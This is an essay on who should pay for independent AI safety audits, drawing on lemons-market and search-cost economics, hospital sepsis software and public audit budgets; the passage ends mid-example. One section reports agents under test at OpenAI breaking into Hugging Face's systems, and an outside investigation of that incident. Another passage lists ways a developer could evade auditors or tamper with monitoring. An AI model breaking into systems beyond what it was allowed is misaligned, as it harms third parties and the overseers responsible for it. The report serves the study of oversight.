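# Public Funding for Independent AI Safety Audits and the Alternative of Developers' Own Safety Signals

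## Why buyers cannot see whether an AI system is safe

In a third-party AI safety audit, an outside body examines an AI developer's system or safety practices and reports the result to someone besides the developer. There are two broad views of who should pay for these audits. One is that buyers and regulators can rarely tell how safe a system is and checking is expensive, so taxpayers should pay part of the cost. The other is that developers profit from a reputation for safety and will pay to prove their systems are safe. Both views start from the fact that developers, who build and sell the systems, know things about them that buyers do not.

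Suppose a hospital wants software that warns staff when a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two developers each say their system is safe and show good test results, but one charges 50% more. The more expensive developer may have spent the difference on testing, or may simply charge more, and the hospital has no quick way to find out which.

Many hospitals face this kind of choice. According to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026), 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI linked to their electronic records in 2024, and sepsis warnings are a typical use. Sellers' own figures can be misleading. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI in healthcare, reports that a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record software, performed far below its advertised level when outside researchers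 tested it. Its AUROC was 0.63. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

The same paper reports that of 2,425 US hospitals using predictive models, 61% check accuracy on their own data and 44% check for bias, with rural hospitals and those in deprived areas checking least. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a review, cites a survey with higher shares, 70.7% and 56.9%. Even on those figures, about three in ten hospitals do not check accuracy on their own data.

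### Who wants to know what

The hospital mostly wants to know how the system will behave on its own patients. A regulator wants to know whether the system meets a legal requirement and, after an accident, what led to it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes a developer who needs to know whether competitors will follow good practice or cut corners. Some members of the public will be harmed if the system fails or criminals misuse it, though they may never buy or use it themselves.

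Publishing everything would not fully solve the problem, because some details would help attackers, some are trade secrets or private user data, and many need an expert to interpret them. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, describe how an auditor can instead see the restricted material and then either vouch for the developer's claims or release a summary of the findings.

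*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "audit" more strictly, for work based on deep access to non-public information about the most capable AI systems and their developers. It divides this work into verification, which is confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training, and evaluation, which is measuring the properties of a system or company. This section uses the broader meaning, because much of what people now call AI auditing involves far less access.

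### What a buyer can learn, and when

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when the buyer can discover them. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can check before paying, from experience qualities, which the buyer discovers through use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which the buyer may never discover, even after use. For example, a car owner whose engine runs again after a repair still cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

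AI safety is a bundle of all three.

| Kind of quality | When the buyer learns it | Examples in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Before purchase | Whether a safety policy exists; published test scores; behaviour in a short trial |
| Experience | In use | Rate of false alarms; frequent errors on the hospital's own patients; loss of accuracy after a change of equipment |
| Credence | Perhaps never | How well the developer guards the model against theft; whether it left out bad test results; rare failures that nobody traces to the software |

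How much a buyer can learn about an AI system before purchase depends on money and skill. A large teaching hospital can test a sepsis model before buying it by running it silently on last year's records, while a small rural hospital will find out how well the model works only by using it on patients. What a hospital learns from use also goes out of date. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* explains that a new scanner, a new scanning protocol or a shift in how common a disease is can degrade a model that used to work well. Developers also change their products, sometimes before any outsider can retest them.

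The credence row matters most for the argument over audits because ordinary market discipline does not work for such qualities. A 2010 review in Jotwell, an online law journal, gives the example of a camera maker. Customers who notice a drop in quality return the product and complain in public. But if the company quietly abandons green manufacturing, the camera works as before, and customers keep paying extra for something they no longer get. Customers likewise cannot tell when an AI developer stops testing for rare failures, at least until one happens and somebody traces the cause.

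*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) shows that sellers of credence goods can have reason to behave honestly under a few conditions. One is that either the customer can verify what the seller supplied or the law makes the seller liable for supplying too little. The model concerns experts who both diagnose a problem and fix it, so it fits software only loosely, but this condition explains why auditing and liability often appear as alternatives to each other.

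### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), named after American slang for bad cars, is the classic account of how hidden quality affects a market. In its example, owners hold used cars whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. The owner knows x, but the buyer knows only the average quality of the cars on sale at the going price.

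At a price of 2, every owner is willing to sell, so average quality is 1. That is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so nobody pays 2. If the price drops to 1.5, owners of cars better than 1.5 keep them, and the average quality on offer falls to 0.75, which a buyer values at 1.125. At any price p, the average quality is p/2, which a buyer values at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p. This is always less than the price, so no car sells. If buyers could see quality and had enough money, trade would create an average of half a unit of value per car.

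Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) sketch the same spiral for AI systems in *When Life Gives You AI*. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a safe sepsis system costs its developer $150,000 a year to supply and is worth $200,000 to the hospital, while a careless one costs $40,000 and is worth $60,000. If eight systems in ten are safe, a system picked at random is worth $172,000 on average, and a price near that covers the safe developer's costs. If only five in ten are safe, the average falls to $130,000. The safe developers then lose money on every sale and leave, and the hospital chooses among careless systems at $60,000 or less. In this example, safe developers can cover their costs only if at least about 64% of the systems are safe.

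### What drives the result

The complete market collapse in Akerlof's example depends on the numbers he chose. If car quality ranges from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 2, then at a price of 2 the average car has quality 1.5 and is worth 2.25 to a buyer, so every car sells. A rule that keeps out the worst products can therefore prevent this collapse, even if buyers still cannot tell good products from very good ones. Every car also sells in the original example if buyers value cars at more than twice what owners do.

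It also matters that safer systems cost more to supply. If they cost less than carelessly built ones, a falling price would drive the careless developers out first. That premise may be partly true for some kinds of safety work, such as finding bugs before customers do, but it is less plausible for months of testing against a failure that might never occur.

The lemons argument also assumes that the developer knows more than the buyer about how safe its system is. Akerlof points out that if both sides share the same uncertain estimate of quality, trade goes ahead much as it would with full information. Brundage and colleagues (2026) say that developers cannot fully understand or anticipate the risks of their own systems. To the extent that this is true, the lemons argument does not apply, because the developer has no private knowledge to hide. An audit may still be worth having as research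 into an unknown danger, but the reasons for funding research differ from the reasons for revealing what a seller already knows.

Finally, buyers in the model cannot learn from experience with a particular seller. Erlei and colleagues tested how much people learn under this condition. In their experiment, 330 participants each made 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews, and could hand any decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or "lemons", about 15%. Participants given no information about the systems used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and their guesses about the number of lemons hardly improved.

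Accuracy labels helped participants answer roughly one more question in ten correctly when three of the ten systems were lemons, even though a third of the lemons carried a good label. The gain was slightly smaller when six were lemons, and too small to distinguish from chance when nine were. Even participants who could identify the good systems with certainty delegated only 58% of their decisions to AI, so better information does not guarantee that people will act on it.

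The experiment tested only how buyers behave. The sellers were simulated and prices were fixed, so careful developers could not withdraw from the market. The pool of systems also changed after every decision, whereas a hospital that uses one product for a year gets to know it.

Evidence that careful AI developers are leaving the market is harder to find. Brundage and colleagues (2026) write that AI markets are "prone to adverse selection", the process Akerlof described, because careful developers have higher costs while careless ones can make similar claims for less. They argue this without measuring it, and several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems. But the hospital market has not collapsed, and seven in ten hospitals already use predictive AI. A milder version of Akerlof's argument fits better. He observes that where buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality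 goes mainly to the whole group of sellers. Trade continues, but a developer who spends more on safety that buyers cannot see earns little for it and so has a reason to spend less.

### Two ways out

One remedy is to make inspection cheaper for the buyer. The inspection cost, which economic models call c, is what a buyer or regulator must spend to find out whether one system meets its safety requirement. If c is low enough, buyers such as hospitals inspect the systems, and careless developers lose sales.

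The other remedy is for sellers to signal their quality. A signal is an observable action that persuades others of hidden quality because a low-quality seller would not profit from copying it. A statement on a website that safety comes first is not a signal, since anyone can post one. Akerlof gives the guarantee as an example of an institution that counteracts hidden quality. It moves the risk from buyer to seller and costs the maker of bad products more than the maker of good ones. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) note in *AI Governance through Markets* that some AI suppliers have similarly offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover their losses, to keep up sales.

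A hundred hospitals could commission one audit of the sepsis system and share the report, which would reduce each hospital's cost of checking. Alternatively, the developer could commission the audit and show customers the result. A pass would signal safety if a careless developer would probably fail, or would have to spend so much to pass that trying would not be worthwhile. The signal also depends on the auditor reporting failures, and Avin and colleagues stress that auditors need strong incentives to report accurately.

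The likely payer differs between the two uses. A developer who expects to pass and win customers has a private reason to pay. With a shared report, each hospital would rather let the other ninety-nine pay, so the examination may never happen even though it would be worth the money to the group. Whoever pays, the report goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues (2026) warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the product.

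### Harm to outsiders, and public money

Even if the hospital could see every risk, it would buy the system that is best for itself, and some risks would still not affect its decision. Outside harm, which economists call a negative externality, is damage to people who are neither buyer nor seller. If thieves steal a general-purpose AI model from a developer with weak security and use it to attack a power company, the power company's customers suffer, but no buyer of the model had much reason to pay extra to protect them. Patients are an intermediate case because they do not sign the contract, but the hospital may be liable for their injuries and so takes some account of them.

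Better information for buyers therefore does little to reduce harm to third parties. Tomei and colleagues treat AI risk as a market failure both because the private costs of AI are not measured and because its external costs are not priced.

A public subsidy is tax money that pays some or all of the cost of audits, auditors or audit tools. It can be a grant to an auditing body, a voucher for a small developer, or funding for a government institute that does the testing itself. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before release, reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding.

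### Whether to audit, who pays and who chooses

People arguing about public funding often conflate three questions: whether an audit should take place, who should pay for it, and who should choose the auditor. Almost any combination of answers is possible. A law can require audits but let developers pay for them and choose the auditor. A government can pay and still let the developer choose. Developers can also pay into a common fund while an independent body appoints the auditor.

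Evidence on one question does not settle the others. If audits make AI systems safer, that is a reason to have them, but developers, their customers or their insurers could still pay for them. If auditors are lenient with the companies that hire them, having someone else choose the auditor might solve the problem without any tax money.

In 2020 Brundage, Avin and their co-authors asked for a task force to research how to conduct and fund third-party audits. The funding question was still open in January 2026, when *Frontier AI Auditing* listed insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers and industry-wide levies as possible payers but recommended none of them, because there was little evidence on how well each would work.

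## What it costs to check an AI system, and who bears the cost

An AI audit costs more than the auditor's fee. Auditors need computing power to test a model or search its records. The developer has to set aside staff and show outsiders information it would rather keep private, and the auditor has to guard that information. When the developer changes the model, some of this work has to be repeated. One investigation in the summer of 2026 provides figures for several of these costs, because the investigators published their terms.

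### The METR investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the incident. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The third, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. They reported their findings, costs and terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

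The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned on two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. At an invented rate of $3,000 per investigator per day, their time on site would cost at most $54,000 for 18 person-days. That excludes analysis and drafting done elsewhere in the four weeks between the agreement and publication. METR took no payment from OpenAI, so it covered its staff costs from other funds. OpenAI also gave up staff time. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth, and staff put together new datasets when the investigators asked for them.

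Computing cost far more than the investigators' days on site. The team used about $400,000 of API credits, which pay for access to a developer's models over the internet, and OpenAI supplied the credits free. The team needed so much computing because it had to study about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The team gave most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

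METR says the work could not have been done in the time available without AI, but that its AI analysts made errors a human researcher would mostly have avoided. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the team took some time to notice. Computing can therefore replace many hours of reading, but an audit still needs experts who can tell when the analysis is wrong.

Free credits are also less useful than cash. These credits paid for OpenAI's own models, and the team did its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, also points out this overlap. METR found no case of the model lying in the analysis but could not rule it out. With $400,000 in cash, the team could have paid for a different developer's model, although OpenAI might not have let the team send confidential records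 to a competitor.

### Access that money does not buy

OpenAI decided what the investigators could see. It gave them the transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages to each other, and it switched off safety filters that interfered with the analysis. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had shut down and closed to its own researchers too.

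OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from June 26 to July 13, 2026. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

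Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than a hundred. The investigators could state whether OpenAI had made any important removals that were not noted in the text, and they reported that it had not.

OpenAI paid METR no fee, but METR still depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR writes that it knew it risked discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

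A government grant could have paid for the staff and the computing, but it could not have given the investigators access to the system. An auditor needs the developer's consent for that, or a law that requires access.

Once an auditor has access, it has to protect what it learns. In a separate post about its own security, METR (2026) describes using internal barriers to protect data from unreleased models and confidential business information, with tighter controls than for its work on public models. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to its account for publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, more than the whole OpenAI investigation used. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal work already uses so much computing. The developer had also provided the credits free, so METR had no bill on which to notice the theft and no natural limit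 on spending.

In May attackers probed METR's systems again, possibly looking for a way into unreleased models. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. It still shut down nearly all its public services temporarily, hired a head of security, bought more help from consultants and made plans to hire a full-time security engineer. An auditor needs most of this protection whether it does two audits a year or twenty. The cost per audit is therefore lower for a large auditor, and a new one has to spend heavily before taking on its first confidential job.

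### Four levels of assurance

The cost of an audit also depends on how sure people want to be of its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers. Higher levels take longer, require more access and leave less room for the developer to mislead the auditor. Their cost figures are loose estimates, which they describe as highly uncertain.

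| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents about that system | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between written policy and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Some of the system's inner workings; samples of training records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Sophisticated fraud; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
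| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | All models and training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

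At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the developer's statements without checking them. It might spend three weeks testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks and report that it found no such ability. The finding would apply to that model and provide little information about the company.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It repeats a sample of the developer's safety tests to check whether the developer ran them as described. It also confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use, since a developer could otherwise submit a safer version for the audit. An audit at this level can uncover carelessness and selective reporting of good results. It requires a wider range of expertise, so the lead auditor may have to hire specialists in fields such as computer security and biology.

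An AAL-3 auditor can examine any part of the company and watches it make major decisions. At AAL-4, auditors also assume that a well-funded developer is actively trying to cheat. Several teams check the company independently, using records from hardware and software built to reveal tampering. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such audits might one day verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

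The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all advanced developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 it judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1, but that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible and would first need large investments. It also says that at AAL-3 someone other than the developer must fund the audit, because auditors might be lenient with companies that pay them. That funding could come from taxpayers or from another source besides the developer.

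The OpenAI investigation does not exactly match any of these levels. Its access to incident records and researchers resembled AAL-2, but six days is much less than the months AAL-2 requires. Its computing bill alone fell within the range the paper gives for an entire AAL-1 audit. This suggests the estimates may be too low for audits that search very large sets of records, although this case involved an exceptional amount of data.

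### Paying again when the model changes

The conclusions of all these audits may soon be out of date. If a developer releases four major updates a year and commissions a new AAL-1 audit for each, the estimated cost rises to between $1.2 million and $2.4 million a year. That begins to approach the estimated cost of continuous oversight at AAL-3, which provides much stronger assurance.

But auditors do not have to repeat the whole audit each time. Brundage and colleagues suggest in-depth reviews at intervals for things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. A new release or a serious accident would prompt an extra review, and software would continuously monitor what changes fastest. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions were no longer met.

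Automation may lower the cost of repeat audits, and auditors can reuse tools they have built. But the same paper predicts that auditors may want to spend more on computing as the consequences of missing a problem grow, which could cancel out the savings. The OpenAI investigation shows how this could happen. AI made it possible to examine far more evidence in six days, and computing costs rose accordingly.

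### What governments already spend

Taxpayers already fund some testing of AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute is the better funded of the two main public bodies discussed here. According to DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, the institute's allocation will drop from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a total of £240 million over those last four years.

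The American equivalent, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which urges Congress to fund NIST's work on AI, reports that Congress set aside $55 million for that work in the previous budget, including $10 million for CAISI. The $55 million was a minimum, but Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the wording for CAISI as "up to" $10 million.

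The administration has asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. In June, a House of Representatives committee approved a bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill becomes law, Congress would have to provide the money through a separate budget law.

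By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. If the centre spent it all on AAL-1 audits, it could pay for 16 to 33 a year at the estimated prices. The real number would be smaller because the centre also does research and studies Chinese models.

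ABC News also reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. In August members of Congress began asking why its AI safety reports were no longer public. A government may still use unpublished results to protect its own networks or to warn a developer privately. But a hospital choosing software can't use them, even though its taxes helped pay for the tests.

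### One audit instead of a hundred

Publication matters because an audit report is useful to any number of readers. Suppose N buyers are considering the same system and each would spend c to inspect it, for a total of N × c. If one audit costing A provides all the information they need, sharing it saves N × c − A.

For example, if a hundred hospitals each spent $20,000 checking a sepsis system, they would spend $2 million in total, much of it on repeating the same tests. Sharing one thorough audit for $400,000 instead would save them $1.6 million. These figures are invented, but a shared audit is cheaper whenever the number of buyers is greater than the cost of the audit divided by the cost of each buyer's own check, which is 20 here.

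A shared audit cannot show how the system will perform on each hospital's own patients and equipment. If each hospital still has to spend $8,000 on a local test, the total is $400,000 for the audit plus $800,000 for local tests, and the saving falls to $800,000. At least 34 hospitals would then have to share the audit for it to save money, instead of just over 20.

The calculation also assumes that every hospital would otherwise have paid for its own inspection, yet about four in ten American hospitals that use predictive models do not check the models' accuracy on local data. A hospital that would never have spent the $20,000 gains only what the information is worth to it, which is presumably less. Leaving local tests aside, if 60 of the hundred hospitals would have inspected the system and the other 40 value the information at $5,000 each, the total benefit is $1.2 million plus $200,000,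 or $1.4 million. After paying for the audit, the hospitals are $1 million better off as a group. Sharing is still clearly worthwhile, but the simple formula overstated the gain by $600,000.

Advocates of public funding can fairly point to this waste, but it is a reason to share an audit, whoever pays for it. The developer could commission the audit for $400,000, publish the report and add $4,000 to the price for each of the hundred hospitals. Even the hospitals that value the information at only $5,000 would benefit. Alternatively, if each extra sale brings in $50,000 of profit, eight new customers would cover the cost of the audit without a price increase.

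The developer is well placed to pay for an audit because it already deals with every customer and can include the cost in the price, so no customer, such as a hospital, can wait for the others to pay. This works only if the developer expects a good result and customers believe the report. Public funding needs a further argument, such as evidence that developers turn down audits that would be worth more to everyone than they cost.

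### What regulators need to see

The duplication argument applies to people deciding whether to buy a product, but regulators also have to deal with systems that nobody is selling. The Hugging Face incident harmed a company other than OpenAI. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release as a product, so it had no customers who might have asked for an audit.

Outsiders have also examined unreleased models on a larger scale. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them, for a report on catastrophic risks. Such a study would be little help to a hospital choosing a sepsis system, but a government has few other ways to find out whether an unreleased model could cause serious harm.

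The testing that NIST wants to fund also goes beyond what most customers would pay for. Gates and Szakal list threats from cyberattacks, chemical weapons and biological weapons, as well as weaknesses in advanced Chinese models. A foreign developer may not want to cooperate with American government testers.

After an accident, a regulator may also need to establish what happened and whether the developer dealt with it properly. OpenAI's agreement with the METR team excluded the second question. A buyer can accept such limits because it can choose another supplier. But a regulator deciding whether a company broke the law needs an auditor who can follow the evidence beyond the questions the company has agreed to. In the paper on assurance levels, auditors have that authority in full only at AAL-3 and above.

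Sharing helps regulators less, since a country usually has only one or a few agencies responsible for a given risk. Governments could still avoid some duplication. If Britain and the United States both test the same model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, they repeat each other's work, much as the hospitals do.

### Why small buyers and small developers are hit hardest

Smaller purchases are not proportionally cheaper to check. Testing a sepsis model takes similar skills and many of the same steps in a hospital with 50 beds as in one with 1,000. If the check costs $20,000, it adds 10% to a large hospital's $200,000 contract but about 67% to a small hospital's $30,000 contract. The small hospital is also less likely to employ anyone who could do it. This fits the finding that rural hospitals check their models least, though they may have other reasons too.

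A published audit helps small buyers most if it covers conditions like theirs. If an audit included only patients at large teaching hospitals, a rural hospital would still have to do much of the checking itself.

Small developers have a similar problem with the cost of an audit. A $300,000 AAL-1 audit would take 30% of the yearly revenue of a developer that earns $1 million, and 0.03% for one that earns $1 billion. The $300,000 estimate is for the most advanced AI companies, and auditing a simple medical product should cost less. But a small developer still has to prepare documents, answer the auditor's questions and pay for tests, with fewer staff to do the work and less revenue to cover the expense.

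A small company that builds its product on another developer's model may be unable to provide what an auditor needs. It has to buy computing at the market price, whereas OpenAI was able to supply $400,000 of credits for its own models, which probably cost it less than an outside customer would have paid. The small company also cannot show an auditor how the model was trained, because it does not know.

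Developers with few customers are at a further disadvantage. In the hospital example, a $400,000 audit is cheaper than separate $20,000 inspections only if more than 20 hospitals share it. A developer with five customers would have to charge each of them $80,000 for the audit. Buyers may then prefer a large supplier whose audit adds little to the price, even if the small developer's system is just as safe.

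Small developers are at a real disadvantage in paying for audits, but that does not automatically justify a subsidy. If an audit costs $400,000 and is worth only $100,000 to a developer's five customers, it is still poor value for them when taxpayers cover the bill. A subsidy could still make sense if the audit also protected people other than the developer and its customers, or if keeping small developers in the market led to better or cheaper products for everyone. Making audits cheaper would reduce some of the problem. Free testing tools, for instance, could be shared by many small developers, which would spread the cost of building them over many products.

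## Sellers who pay for the buyer's inspection

Developers, as well as taxpayers, could help a small hospital pay for an inspection. The developer could provide free computing for a trial, send staff to help run it, or refund part of the cost, much as car dealers offer cash for a test drive. A developer with a good system has more reason to make such an offer, because more of the inspections it pays for will end in a sale. The hospital may therefore learn something about the system from the offer, before any testing starts.

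*Subsidizing Sequential Search* (Candelas, Immorlica and Lucier, 2026) models this idea mathematically. The paper is about markets in general rather than AI safety, and AI appears in it as an assistant that shops on a buyer's behalf. It is relevant to safety audits because the model is a precise version of the argument that good sellers will pay for buyers to check them. The same equations apply when a government pays part of the bill, so seller and government funding can be compared.

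### What to inspect first

The model builds on a rule from *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) for someone who has several options, must pay to examine each one, and can keep only the best.

In the simplest case, the prize is yes-or-no. A suitable sepsis system is worth u to the hospital and an unsuitable one is worth nothing. A particular system has a chance t of being suitable, and finding out costs c. Weitzman's rule gives each system a score, or index:

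index = u − c/t

The fraction c/t is the average amount the hospital would spend to find one suitable system if it kept inspecting systems of that kind. For example, if an inspection costs $20,000 and one system in four is suitable, the average is $80,000. The hospital should inspect systems in descending order of index and stop when it finds a suitable one or when every remaining index is negative.

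When all suitable systems are worth the same, the hospital should start with the one that offers the highest chance of success per dollar of inspection. Suppose a suitable system is worth $100,000. System A has an 80% chance of being suitable and costs $20,000 to inspect, while system B has a 50% chance and costs $10,000. A's index is $75,000 and B's is $80,000, so the hospital should start with B, even though A is more likely to suit it. Starting with B leaves the hospital $70,000 better off on average, compared with $68,000 if it starts with A.

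Weitzman calls many of the model's assumptions unrealistic. One is that the options are independent, so that inspecting one reveals nothing about the others. Many AI products run on the same few underlying models, so a fault in one may well be present in another.

The rule also assumes that the buyer inspects a product before taking it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, found that both the best order of inspection and the best time to stop can change if the buyer may take a product without inspecting it. Hospitals that use a model without checking its accuracy on their own patients do something close to taking a product uninspected.

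### How a small cost can raise prices

Inspection costs can also affect what buyers pay. *A Model of Price Adjustment* (Diamond, 1971) studies a market in which many identical firms sell the same product and customers have to visit a shop to learn its price. The price rose to the monopoly level, which maximised the firms' joint profits, rather than settling at the competitive level.

Suppose several developers sell identical systems that cost $100,000 to supply and are worth $200,000 to a hospital. The hospital gets one quote free, and each further quote takes $1,000 of staff time. If everyone charges $100,000, one developer can raise its price to $100,900 without losing customers, because another quote would cost a hospital more than the $900 it would save. The other developers can do the same, and then they can all raise their prices again. Anderson and Renault (2016), in *Firm pricing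 with consumer search*, describe this as prices ratcheting up. The increases stop at $200,000. Hospitals correctly expect the same price everywhere, so none of them seeks a second quote, and the price stays high.

Diamond warned that this exact outcome depends heavily on the assumptions. Prices are lower if firms care about keeping customers. Anderson and Renault add that competition returns if some buyers can search for free, or if products differ enough for buyers to look for a better match. AI systems differ and hospitals renew contracts, so the extreme result is unlikely in this market. Diamond's result still shows that even a small cost of checking can weaken competition.

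*Competitive pricing despite search costs if lower price signals quality* (Heinsalu, 2018) models a market in which good sellers have lower costs than bad sellers. A good seller cuts its price to the level of a bad seller's costs, which a bad seller cannot profitably match. Customers who see a higher price conclude that the seller is bad and look elsewhere. Bad sellers then have to cut their prices too, so prices across the market end up close to competitive.

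This works only if better products cost less to supply. Heinsalu finds that if they cost more, sellers charge at least their monopoly price. Safer AI systems probably do cost more, which is also an assumption of the lemons argument. Fines and lawsuits could make careless systems more expensive than safe ones once the developer has paid for the damage. Without them, a low price is no evidence of safety. Heinsalu adds that sellers have other ways to signal quality, including warranties and independent testers, and will use whichever gives good sellers the greatest cost advantage.

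### Why better sellers offer more

In the model by Candelas and colleagues, each seller knows its own t, the chance that its product suits the buyer. The buyer knows only how t varies across sellers. Before any inspection, each seller announces a payment s, from zero to the full inspection cost c, that it will owe if the buyer inspects its product, whatever the result. Candelas and colleagues call this payment a subsidy, but it comes from the seller, not from taxes.

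Each dollar of payment costs the seller p dollars. If the seller pays in cash, p is 1. It could be less than 1 for a developer that gives away computing on its own machines, or more than 1 if an intermediary adds a charge. A sale brings the seller a profit of 1, before it subtracts these payments. If an offer of s leads the buyer to inspect with probability q(s), the seller's average profit is:

(t − ps) × q(s)

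The seller pays after every inspection but earns revenue only from those that end in a sale. If the payment is $25,000, a seller that suits half of its buyers spends $50,000 per sale, while one that suits one in ten spends $250,000. A buyer's attention is therefore worth more to the better seller.

The proof compares two sellers whose products have chances t and t′ of being suitable, where t′ is higher. Suppose the buyer inspects them with probabilities q and q′. Neither seller would rather make the other's offer. This condition gives two inequalities, which combine to give (t′ − t)(q′ − q) ≥ 0, so the better seller is at least as likely to be inspected. No seller would pay more for a lower chance of inspection, so the better seller also offers at least as much money. The buyer therefore does best to inspect the product with the highest offer first, since it is both cheaper to inspect and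 more likely to be suitable.

This is a signal in the sense of Michael Spence's signalling model, because copying it would not pay a worse seller.

### Who gets inspected

The model allows many outcomes. In one, no seller offers anything, because buyers would take any offer as a sign of a bad product. Candelas and colleagues exclude such outcomes by assuming that buyers who see an unexpected offer don't attribute it to a type of seller that would lose money by making it. With two or more sellers, only one outcome remains.

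In that outcome, sellers with a low t offer nothing and the buyer never inspects them. Sellers with a middling t separate, meaning that their offers rise with t and the buyer can work out t from the offer. The best sellers may pool, meaning that they all refund the full inspection cost c and the buyer cannot tell them apart. Pooling happens because the refund cannot be larger than c.

Two break-even conditions determine the lowest t that the buyer inspects. The seller breaks even when its average revenue t equals the cost of its payment, ps. The buyer breaks even when its average benefit, ut, equals its share of the inspection cost, c − s. If u = 1, combining them gives:

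lowest t = pc/(1 + p), with a payment of c/(1 + p)

Above that point, a slightly larger payment has to cost a seller exactly what the extra attention brings in, or the seller would change its offer. Adding up these small steps gives the payment for each t:

s(t) = [t − A(t)/q(t)] / p

Here q(t) is the chance that the buyer inspects a seller of type t. A(t) is the area under q between the cutoff and t, which equals the seller's average profit.

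Candelas and colleagues do not test the model on data, but they suggest how others could. For example, on a platform where sellers pay for inspections, payments should rise with other measures of quality.

### An example with two developers

The paper does not include the following example. Its figures come from applying the paper's formulas to an invented market.

Two developers each offer a sepsis system to the same hospital. A suitable system is worth $100,000 to the hospital, and selling it brings the developer $100,000 before any payment for inspections. An inspection costs $50,000, and the developers pay their share in cash. In units of $100,000, u = 1, c = 0.5 and p = 1. Each developer's t is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

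Without payments, the hospital cannot tell the developers apart. An inspection costs $50,000 and has a 50% chance of finding a system worth $100,000, so on average the hospital gains nothing by inspecting.

With payments, the cutoff is 0.5/2 = 0.25. The hospital inspects a developer above the cutoff unless the other developer is better and its system turns out to be suitable. The chance of this exception is (1 − t²)/2, so the chance of inspection is q(t) = (1 + t²)/2. The payment formula gives the following results.

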